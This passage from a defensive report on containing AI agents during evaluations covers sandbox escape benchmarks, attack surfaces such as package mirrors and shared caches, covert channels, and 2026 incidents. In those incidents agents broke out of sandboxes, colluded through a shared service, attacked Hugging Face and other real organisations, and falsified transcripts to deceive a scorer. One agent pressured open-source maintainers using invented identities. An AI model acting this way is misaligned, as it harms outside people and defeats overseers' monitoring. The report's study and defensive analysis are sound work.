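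Some of that improvement must come from the token limit, which was 40 times higher. In the original test, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Marchand and colleagues also compare Opus 4.5's share of successful attempts with the share of scenarios that Mythos Preview solved at least once, which is an easier standard. Comparing the share of successful attempts for both models gives roughly 50% for Opus 4.5 and 84% for Mythos Preview, which is still a large increase. Mythos Preview also solved scenarios on which every earlier model had failed.

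A container that survives a short test may therefore fail against the same model in a longer one. Many of the original attempts cost about $1 each, so an attacker could afford many of them. An agent with a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt at a scenario would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The real figure for level 3 may be lower, because an average of 40% can combine scenarios the agent always solves with others it never solves.

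Telling the model which weakness was present roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios, but made little difference to GPT-5 after the early part of a run. An evaluator therefore can't safely assume that an agent will fail if it isn't told where the flaw is.

GPT-5.2 scored 27%, well below its predecessor GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but it also stopped working before its tokens ran out in 92.3% of its failures and used refusal-like language in about 46% of its attempts. Its score probably reflects reluctance as well as ability, and a threat model for hostile agents can't be based on that reluctance.

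The newer models often failed for a different reason. The sandbox stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and in 47% to 65% of the failures of each of the other three new models, usually because the agent's own attack had crashed it. Sometimes the whole virtual machine crashed. In an ordinary set-up, the same kernel crash would have brought down the host and ended every other run on it. The researchers counted crashes as failures because a crash would attract attention and stop the agent, but this means the scores may understate what these models can do.

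SandboxEscapeBench tests agents in containers with known flaws. It doesn't estimate how often a patched and correctly configured container would fail, and it excludes attacks on the hypervisor and the hardware. The related *SandboxBench* from Inspect Evals includes a default container with no deliberate weakness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not escape from it. That model dates from 2025, and the benchmark's "Contained" verdict can mean that the sandbox blocked the agent or that the agent never made a working attempt.

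How much the results should worry an evaluator depends mainly on whether their own containers have such flaws. Rashidi confirmed one such flaw, since patched, in a container program that many agent sandboxes depend on. Evaluators can also use models to look for problems first. In a July 2026 post, AISI described using frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations.

### Allowed services on the network

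Suppose the leap-year task requires Python packages, and the evaluator doesn't want the agent to reach the internet. A common solution is a package mirror, an internal server that fetches packages from the public index and passes them to the sandbox. The sandbox can connect only to the mirror, so the agent seems to be cut off from everything else.

The mirror, however, has to communicate with both the sandbox and the internet, and it processes requests that the agent writes. If its software has a flaw, a hostile agent may take control of it and gain its access, such as an internet connection, stored credentials or a route to other internal servers. The allowed service is therefore part of the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can try to break in. According to OpenAI's account of the July 2026 incident, relayed in Beardslee's *In AI, No One Can Hear the Sandbox Scream*, the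 model's first success was against a service of this kind.

Lampson's rule requires the mirror to be either confined or trusted. A confined mirror would run on its own virtual machine, hold no valuable credentials, have no route to internal systems and offer only the packages the task needs. A trusted mirror would be part of the trusted base and need the same patching and testing as the hypervisor. The safest option is to install the packages before the run and remove the mirror.

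When a task needs network access, METR's strict setting has the person who configures the evaluation choose the list of allowed destinations, and the task can't add to it. Access to a named site covers only that exact name and the two standard web ports. Even permission to reach the whole internet doesn't include the platform's internal network. In the stricter Kata configurations, the proxy that enforces the list runs outside the virtual machine, so an agent with full control inside the machine still can't extend the list.

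These rules control where data can go more tightly than what it contains. METR's Kata configurations also record all traffic into and out of the virtual machine and end the run when the record reaches about 8 GiB. That limit might interrupt the theft of a very large file, but it is unlikely to stop the theft of an access key, which is usually less than a hundred bytes long.

### Other agents running in parallel

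Two agents on separate virtual machines may still be able to communicate if both can reach the same service. One agent can leave something there for the other to read. The kernel boundary doesn't prevent this, because neither agent has to cross it.

gVisor's demonstration system has this structure by design. Its three agents meet on a chat server, which runs in a gVisor sandbox of its own. Every component can be properly isolated from the host while the agents exchange as many messages as they like. An evaluator who connects 50 sandboxes to one package cache may create a similar meeting place by mistake.

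Making the service read-only helps but may not be enough. A cache keeps copies of what agents request, so one agent's requests may affect how quickly it responds to others. Agents can use that difference in timing as one of Lampson's covert channels. Even a channel that carries one bit a second can transfer 450 bytes in an hour, enough for a short message or an access key. Agents on the same physical machine may have similar channels through its processor and memory.

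A shared service can also spread an attack between sandboxes. If one agent takes over the package cache, it can alter the packages that other sandboxes install. The agents in those sandboxes may then run code the first agent chose, even if they had no contact with it.

To keep runs isolated, the evaluator has to give each one its own copy of every service or show that any shared service can't carry information between them. Separate copies are easier to reason about but use more memory and take longer to start. The evaluator can compromise by sharing a service only among runs that would gain little from communicating, such as attempts at unrelated tasks. This reduces how much communication between runs can distort the scores, but one hostile agent can still affect many runs.

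### Credentials and clues about the evaluator

An agent can't steal a credential that isn't in its sandbox, so the strongest protection is to leave credentials out. METR's cluster keeps out the model provider's key and also rejects any sandbox that contains the platform's own access tokens or stored secrets, with an exception for the proxy that controls network access.

If the agent software itself runs in the sandbox, the evaluator can give it a fake key and let a proxy outside add the real one. The agent never sees the real key, but it can still use the service that the key opens, so the evaluator also has to limit which requests the proxy forwards. For example, the proxy could allow requests to one model and block those that list files, change settings or use other models.

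Sharing a token between tasks makes such limits harder to apply. All tasks in an evaluation on METR's platform use the same token for model requests, so METR can restrict the model providers' own web tools only for the whole evaluation. It warns users who try to set a stricter limit for a single task that the limit won't apply.

An AISI experiment illustrates how much an environment can reveal without an obvious leak. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes how researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and asked it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first, the only connections out of the sandbox were internal proxies to language models.

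The agent identified AISI by name from network settings and security certificates, and inferred an employee's full name from a username in the container's settings. It also identified the cloud provider and the hardware, and worked out how AISI's internal proxy handled requests. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct an accurate timeline of some of the institute's research. Hiding a key would not have prevented this last discovery, because the information came from a service the agent could use.

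AISI strengthened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. For example, the researchers added a proxy layer to conceal internal addresses and assumed that all relevant traffic would pass through it. The agent then identified AISI through a connection that bypassed the proxy.

Details like these make other attacks easier. An agent that knows the cloud provider and software versions can narrow down which flaws to try, and an employee's name could help it impersonate a colleague. The agent could also disclose the information to outside services, by choice or because of a prompt injection.

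The leak also threatens the evaluation's validity. AISI is particularly concerned that an agent that recognises a test may sandbag, or deliberately perform badly to appear less capable. A low score on a dangerous skill would then be falsely reassuring. Removing every identifying detail may not solve the problem, because an unusually empty environment is itself a sign of a test.

AISI told the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what a determined agent could discover, not how often agents look. It also involved only one agent on one platform. Even so, it would be unwise to build a sandbox whose security depends on the agent's ignorance. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar point in 1975 with their principle of open design, which says that a protection mechanism should hold even if attackers know how it works. A hypervisor can meet that standard, but a test that depends on the agent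 not knowing it is being tested can't.

### The harness that reads the agent's output

The harness has to read command output, files and error messages from the sandbox for the agent to work. It typically also has access to the model, the logs and the answer keys. A flaw in how it handles the sandbox's output could let an agent escape without attacking the kernel.

The harness therefore has to treat what it receives as untrusted data, as a safe scorer does. Log viewers have to do the same. Inspect's limits on command output and file size (100 megabytes per file by default) also stop a runaway program from overwhelming the evaluation.

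The harness can also give the agent extra privileges by mistake. Suppose a tool reads files for an agent with restricted rights, but the harness carries out the request as the container's root user. The agent can then read files that it couldn't open itself. To prevent this, AISI tells developers to specify the agent's user account whenever a tool reads or writes files on the agent's behalf.

METR assumes that a task's code may take over the runner, the part of the harness that conducts the evaluation, so it doesn't rely on the runner's checks for security. Instead, the cluster's central control software checks every new container against a list of approved settings and rejects unfamiliar settings until someone has reviewed them. METR acknowledges that a compromised runner could still change some of the network and storage rules for its own evaluation.

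Even an error message can help an agent. When METR's platform blocks a model request that uses a forbidden web tool, the error message omits the setting that would permit it, because the model under test may be reading the message.

Commercial coding agents often run the harness and the agent's commands on the same machine, which makes flaws in the harness more serious. Rashidi describes two vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code, both since patched, that let a malicious project take effect before the user had decided whether to trust it. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest for finding unknown software flaws, participants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only made the model misbehave, so these vulnerabilities were in the surrounding software.

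### Layers, monitoring and shutdown

Since any boundary may have an unknown flaw, evaluators combine several, an approach called defence in depth. An agent might have to escape a container, then a virtual machine, and then get past the network rules. Each step also gives the evaluator another chance to notice the escape attempt.

The benefit of adding layers depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a container and a virtual machine each fail in 1% of attacks. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of attacks. Now suppose that in 0.2% of attacks a single fault, such as an administrator password that works on both, defeats both layers. The combined failure rate rises to about 0.21%, or 21 times as high. Over 1,000 independent attacks, the chance of at least one escape rises from about 10% to 88%.

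The numbers are invented, and real attacks aren't independent, because an agent that finds a working method can use it again. The calculation still shows why adding another layer may help less than removing a fault that several layers share. Shared passwords, administrators and services deserve particular attention.

Monitoring can catch what the boundaries let through, but only if the agent can't alter the records. An agent with full control of a sandbox can delete or falsify the logs inside it, so the evaluator needs records kept outside, such as logs of network traffic at the boundary and of the model's requests to the harness. METR's stricter Kata configurations also record program starts from within the virtual machine, and they halt the machine if a record is lost. METR says that its testing has never produced such a halt and that no alarm covers it.

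Someone has to act on monitoring records, and by then the agent may have done damage. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. Monitoring helped the team contain the incident within roughly an hour of discovery, but agents had already acted against real people and organisations.

Human approval can stop an action before it happens. METR recommends it for high-risk evaluations, with a person reviewing the agent's tool calls live and ending the run if the agent exceeds its scope. This is slow. For 500 runs of 40 commands each, an approver taking ten seconds per command would need about 56 hours and would probably become less attentive over time. Approval is more practical for a few sensitive actions, such as sending data to a new destination.

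A shutdown must not depend on the agent's cooperation. METR's platform has one command that stops a run gracefully and another that removes it immediately. It allows a sandbox no more than 30 seconds to finish after a deletion request, because a longer period could keep the machine occupied and delay the clean-up. But deleting a sandbox affects only what is inside it. If the agent has copied a key or started a program on another system, the evaluator also has to revoke the key or find the program.

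All of these measures depend on someone configuring them correctly. Rashidi found that all the enforcement mechanisms in the papers he reviewed depend on an honest policy author and don't address mistakes in the policy. One of them reportedly reduced attackers' success from 74.6% to zero under a strict policy, provided nobody compromised the enforcement software. A filter can enforce its rules perfectly and still let an agent out if the evaluator has allowed the wrong destination. METR's strict setting guards against some of these mistakes by preventing a run from starting when one of its controls can't be applied, but it can't determine whether a destination the evaluator deliberately allowed is safe.

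## Which assumptions failed in the evaluation incidents of 2026?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under evaluation had acted against real people or organisations. All the evaluations tested hacking skills, usually by asking the agent to capture a flag, a secret string that proves it has broken into a target. To measure the models' full ability, the evaluators had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The incidents otherwise resulted from quite different mistakes.

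| Incident | Assumption about the agent | Assumption about the environment | What was false | What was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests (July) | Each agent would work alone on its own task | The package service only supplied packages, and the tasks had intended solutions | Agents could communicate through the service and reach the internet through a flaw in it; many tasks had no intended solution | The independence of the runs, OpenAI's own systems, Hugging Face and users of other services |
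| Anthropic's models at the testing firm Irregular (April to July) | The agent would attack only simulated targets | There was no internet connection | There was a live connection | Three organisations, and the validity of six runs |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular (reported in July) | The agent would attack only simulated targets | There was no internet connection, and the target's name was fictional | There was a live connection, and the name belonged to a real website | The website, and the validity of the run |
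| AISI's cyber test (July) | The agent would use the internet only for legitimate purposes, without explicit rules | Virtual machines protected AISI's other systems | The assumption about the agent; the virtual machines held | Software maintainers and other people online, and the independence of some runs |

### The package service at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task specifies a software vulnerability that the agent has to exploit to capture a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, every run had its own container without direct internet access. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally.

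*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

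Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete as instructed, because the specified vulnerability gave no route to the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets have this problem, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), though some of these may be possible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer they could work.

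Agents that got stuck looked for other routes to the flag, noticed traces of other agents in the package service, and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched eventually took part. Permission to install packages was enough to let them communicate, because the service didn't separate its users' activity. But reaching the internet required a previously unknown vulnerability in the service.

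About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board as the attack grew joined it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers.

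Separating runs keeps a benchmark's statistics sound, and at OpenAI it was also a security measure. The agents shared credentials and discoveries, and one coordinated hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the rest, which an isolated agent would have little reason to do.

### Did the agents want the answers or the scorer?

In its first account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had attacked Hugging Face to get test solutions from its production database.

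Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to deceive it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They hesitated to submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by an unintended route.

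The belief was mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The effect on the pass rate is unclear because Wijk and colleagues did not establish what the agents eventually submitted, and many runs ended abruptly on July 12. However, runs in which agents helped one another could not measure what each could do alone.

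The two accounts of the motive partly overlap. The search for Hugging Face credentials began after an agent found a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark, and agents later downloaded a private file from that benchmark. In August, OpenAI still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues have stronger evidence on motive because they traced the attack through the agents' messages and reasoning, but they had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that Sol made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

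The disagreement affects how evaluators can prevent attacks. If agents want only the answers, an evaluator can remove much of the incentive to attack by keeping the answers out of reach. But if agents want to understand the scorer, they have a reason to attack even when they already know every answer, and any system that might hold records of earlier evaluations becomes a target.

### Falsified transcripts

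The agents' concern about the scorer also led them to tamper with transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, at least 96 in total. Agents had gained control of part of the system that carries out their commands, so a transcript could show one command when the system had run another.

All the successful falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They found no agent that had altered its record retroactively, but they could not rule it out. Their automated search missed some known cases, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%. At least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Agents that explained their purpose always said it was to deceive the automatic scorer, not human reviewers.

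OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is difficult to reconcile with the evidence from Wijk and colleagues, who found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them and believe that a scorer reviewing the agents' conduct would have used transcripts of this kind. Perhaps OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after it was stored. But an entry can also be false when it is first recorded, which would still mislead a reader who relies on the log.

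Keeping logs outside the sandbox isn't enough, because an outside log can't correct false information from a component that the agent controls. That component is part of the trusted base even if the evaluator thinks of it as ordinary infrastructure.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to discover that its assumptions were wrong. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note in the package service asking others for a missing file. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the service. Around the same time, an internal team observed forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

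On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents used the service so heavily that it became unavailable, and the investigation that followed showed that agents had gained administrator control of it.

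OpenAI then rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new research workloads and blocked the vulnerability it had found. It resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents reached the public internet again the next day.

The repair dealt with one flaw but left the underlying design in place. Agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to find vulnerabilities still shared a complex service that could connect to the internet. OpenAI also reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise at the time that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. Its responders had identified the board more than a week earlier, but that information did not reach those leaders.

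OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was in progress. Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's response began with a July 19 alert about activity on its own systems. Leftover state caused another failure that day, with far worse consequences than an inflated score. Agents using a different internal model regained administrator access to the package service with material that earlier agents had left there.

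### Tests that were supposed to be offline

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records, starting on July 23. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have accessed the internet, and identified three incidents the next day. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. The three incidents occurred in six of those runs and affected three organisations.

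Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, provided the environment. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet. As a result, the models encountered real systems and at first mistook them for part of the exercise.

The three models behaved differently. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The model continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded in the hour it was available. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

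The earliest of these cases was in April, so the false assumption went uncorrected for about three months. Two of the affected organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on July 30. A fail-closed network check before the first run would probably have caught the mistake in seconds.

OpenAI (2026) describes a similar incident involving its models at Irregular in an August 4 post. The models were again told that there was no internet access, but the environment had a live connection. The exercise's fictional target had a name that happened to belong to a real website. A model attacked the real site, apparently believing it was part of the simulation, and then found and used credentials for it. Irregular has not identified any effect beyond the site's own data. It also told OpenAI about related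 incidents in the same environment involving other AI companies.

These cases show how a false instruction can make a cooperative agent dangerous to others. If the evaluator tells an agent to attack a simulated network and says nothing else is reachable, the agent has good reason to treat everything it finds as a legitimate target. Safety then depends on whether the agent notices the evaluator's mistake. The run is also worthless as a measurement, since breaking into a stranger's website doesn't show that the agent could have solved the exercise.

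### Deliberate internet access at AISI

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, which they could use to download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted an older and a newer cyber range (simulated network). In 10 of these runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
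|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI gives the totals, the runs for the first two models and the actions for each. The other figures follow by subtraction. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

The worst case involved an open-source project, whose maintainers an agent tried to trick into accepting malicious code. The agent researched the maintainers and invented identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human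 vigilance.

The agents in AISI's sandbox acted through a connection that the institute had provided. None escaped or tried to, and the virtual machines protected the institute's other systems as intended. An evaluator who checked only for escapes would have concluded that the test was safe.

The limits on what agents could do over that connection were mostly unstated. According to OpenAI's account of the case, the prompt listed the simulated networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

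An error in the prompt also led some agents to believe, incorrectly, that they had to go beyond the task's scope to complete it. As at OpenAI, a task that seemed impossible may have encouraged them to look for less acceptable methods. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents acted similarly in some runs where they had all the information they needed.

The internet also connected runs that were supposed to be separate, even though each agent had its own virtual machine. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The nine Mythos 5 runs in the table therefore shouldn't be read as nine independent decisions to misbehave.

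### A broken boundary, a missing one and an unenforced one

The easiest case to recognise is one where an agent breaks a boundary, and the remedy is better containment. OpenAI's controls blocked containers from connecting directly to the internet, but agents got past them by exploiting an unknown flaw.

At Irregular, everyone involved believed that the environment was offline, but nothing separated the agents from the internet. A stronger virtual machine would not have helped, since the agents could reach the internet without leaving the one they had. The setup lacked a test of network access from inside the virtual machine, repeated whenever the configuration changed.

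AISI set its boundary only through an incomplete instruction. The evaluators had a clear idea of which systems the agents were authorised to attack, but the network did not enforce that limit. A fuller instruction would have helped with a cooperative agent, but the evaluators would have needed an allowlist to restrain an agent that ignores instructions.

OpenAI's incident involved all three failures. Agents broke the boundary between their containers and the internet. They could also exchange messages through the package service, because it had no boundary between its users. OpenAI instructed agents to use only the specified vulnerability, but its scorer did not check whether they had. If OpenAI had repaired only the broken boundary, agents could still have exchanged messages and passed with flags obtained without using that vulnerability.

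Calling all of these events escapes has caused some of the confusion about them. The word suggests that the sandbox was too weak and that evaluators should buy a stronger one. A stronger sandbox would have been a reasonable response to part of OpenAI's incident, but it would not have fixed the faults at Irregular and AISI.

### Configuration errors or bad conduct?

The serious disagreement about the incidents is whether to blame the environments or the agents. Some commentators also suspected that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful models, according to the legal news service Out-Law. This is hard to believe of the largest one, because Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

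Much of the evidence supports the first explanation. Without an internet connection, none of the agents could have affected an outside organisation. The models also lacked their usual safeguards, and many had impossible or wrongly described tasks. OpenAI later tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. Using the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's commercial products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. The experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself, but so large a difference suggests that the set-up strongly affects the model's behaviour.

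The configuration does not explain why agents in similar situations behaved differently. At AISI, all seven models had internet access, but about 21% of the Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions, compared with 3% of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs and none of the runs by the other five models. These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs were connected to one another. At Irregular, one model stopped after recognising a real system and another, Opus 4.7, carried on, although no configuration error forced it to. The two models were working on different exercises, so this comparison is only suggestive.

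Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points to another weakness in the configuration argument. Anthropic's models had reached the internet by mistake at Irregular, but AISI had granted access deliberately. That decision may have been unwise for such capable models, but the connection worked as planned. AISI misjudged how the agents would use it.

OpenAI's findings about training suggest that the two explanations are less separate than they seem. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In other tasks, the expected tools were missing or broken, and agents earned rewards by searching the surrounding systems for alternatives. This probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the research model behind most of the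 Hugging Face attack. That model had also trained while agents could use the unintended message board and internet access.

A configuration error in training can therefore give the model a habit that persists into its next evaluation. If so, fixing the evaluation environment removes the opportunity to act on the habit but not the habit itself, which may also return after retraining if the environment isn't fixed.

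How much blame the agent deserves also depends on what it knew. The configuration adequately explains the behaviour of the OpenAI model that apparently mistook a real website for a simulated one. It is a much weaker explanation for Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real, and for the agents that acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. The AISI case is harder to judge because the institute can't yet say when the Mythos 5 agent understood that it was affecting the real world.

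Sandbox designers don't have to wait for an answer. AISI has concluded that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its limits.

### What the evaluators changed

OpenAI's emergency measures began on July 20, when it stopped ExploitGym, required all workloads in the affected research environment to run in microVMs and initially denied them outbound network access. It later removed the package service from that environment. By July 25, it had also stopped all training and use of the research model.

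OpenAI's longer-term plan prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly through another service. Two independent sets of network controls are supposed to enforce this, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack the research environment regularly, to find weaknesses before an agent under evaluation does. In August, it said several of these measures were still in progress.

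OpenAI is also expanding the automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions to training and evaluation. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. With hindsight, it estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. An alert did reach staff on June 27, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI addresses that mistake more directly with a new rule, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

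AISI's changes focus on test design. Evaluators must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, the only evaluations that lacked them. It is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run, instead of raising an alarm afterwards as in July. It is also adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, which should reduce the pressure on agents to look for another. AISI is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

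The incidents at Irregular raised the question of who must verify an environment when one company supplies the model and another runs the test. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access, credentials, monitoring and stopping conditions with outside testers. Irregular paused the evaluations involved in OpenAI's case, added safeguards to the environment and began work on a white paper about containment. If both companies check the connection, the test doesn't depend on one company correctly understanding what the other did.

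## How should a team choose the isolation for a benchmark?

A team has to choose its isolation before it knows how the agent will behave. It can find out beforehand what it is running, what the agent can reach and what a mistake would cost, so it should settle those points before deciding how far to trust the agent:

1. List what needs protection: the score, the team's own systems and people outside.
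2. List everything the agent can reach, including services that pass its requests on.
3. Judge how capable the agent is, and check whether anyone has switched off its refusals.
4. Ask whether the task rewards skill at attacking systems.
5. Estimate the worst realistic consequence and who would suffer it.
6. Choose the agent to design for: cooperative, gaming or hostile. The answer may differ between the score and everything else.
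7. Choose the measures.
8. Test the boundary before the first run.
9. Write down which events will reopen the decision.

An agent needs little containment if it can reach nothing of value, whatever its intentions, and a good deal if it has real credentials, even if it means well. The sixth step is therefore a poor place to start, though many teams would start there because it seems to be the main question.

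### Threats besides the agent

Singh and colleagues sort the threats to a test environment into ten classes, only one of which is a misaligned or malicious system under test. Two others concern robots and industrial equipment: attackers who falsify sensor readings, and attackers who tamper with the link between a simulation and a physical machine. The remaining seven can affect an ordinary agent benchmark:

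- outside attackers who break into the evaluation's infrastructure;
- other users of the same physical machines;
- insiders who alter the records or select the results;
- suppliers of compromised software packages or other components;
- people who game the benchmark;
- people who mishandle private data in the logs;
- decision-makers who treat a narrow test as proof that a system is safe.

The list is a useful check on the first two steps, because a team that fully trusts its agent may still install a compromised package or publish logs that contain an access key.

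In Singh and colleagues' scheme, the benchmark-gaming actor is a "submitter", a person or team rather than an agent. Submitters inflate a result by exploiting public tasks, random seeds or scoring rules, for example by submitting many times and keeping the best attempt. The proposed remedies are private test sets, changing tasks, audits for leaked answers and independent retests, none of which would stop an agent from editing its own test report. The scheme also puts agents that maximise their score in the same class as agents that try to escape, but the two need different defences. A benchmark with a public leaderboard may have to deal with both gaming submitters and gaming agents.

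### Capability, refusals and attack skills

Capability matters because it determines which boundaries might fail. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that publishes security guidance, retells an incident from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (CoSAI, 2026). A simulated user asked the model to escape its container and send a message, and it did. It then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic states that the machine was separate from the one holding the model's weights and that the incident doesn't show a full escape from containment. Still, a team that asks a model to carry out one attack can't assume that it will do nothing further.

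Refusals are a weak basis for a boundary because they vary between models and versions. CoSAI points out that further training can completely remove them from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

Teams often have good reason to switch refusals off. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) tests whether agents can speed up the training and running of AI models, which has nothing to do with hacking. But Claude Opus 5.5 received formal scores on only 10 of the 20 tasks, because its provider's service stopped the other runs with a warning that they might violate safety policy. A score based on half the tasks is hard to compare with one based on all of them. Switching refusals off would solve this, but the sandbox would then have to stop actions the model might otherwise have declined to take.

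A task that rewards attack skills raises the risk further. It gives the agent suitable tools and a reason to use them. The commands used to solve it also look much like commands used to attack the sandbox itself, so a monitor has more difficulty telling permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

### A worked example of expected loss

A team can compare set-ups by adding the cost of running each to its expected loss. If *C* is the cost, *p* the chance of serious harm and *L* the loss if that harm occurs, then

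expected total = *C* + *pL*

In a hypothetical example, a team plans 500 runs of a hacking benchmark and is choosing between containers with internet access and virtual machines without it. In the containers, each run would have a 1 in 25,000 chance of seriously harming a third party. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one run causes such harm is 1 − (1 − 1/25,000)⁵⁰⁰, or about 2%.

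| | Containers with internet access | Virtual machines without internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the campaign | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Chance of serious harm | 2% | 0.1% |
| Loss if it occurs | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected total | $120,000 | $65,000 |

The stronger set-up costs three times as much to run but is cheaper overall once expected losses are included, even though the weaker one would cause no serious harm in 98 campaigns out of 100. The extra $40,000 is worth paying if it lowers the chance of a $5 million loss by more than 0.8 percentage points ($40,000 divided by $5 million). If the worst outcome were instead a ruined $20,000 server, the stronger set-up's 1.9-point reduction in risk would save only $380 on average, and the containers would be the sensible choice.

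The result also depends on whose losses the team counts. Suppose the team would bear only a tenth of the $5 million loss, and the company whose systems the agent broke into would bear the rest. Counting only its own losses, the team gets an expected total cost of $30,000 for the containers and $60,500 for the virtual machines, so it picks the containers, even though they are worse overall. The team therefore has to include harm to third parties deliberately, because that harm won't appear in its own budget.

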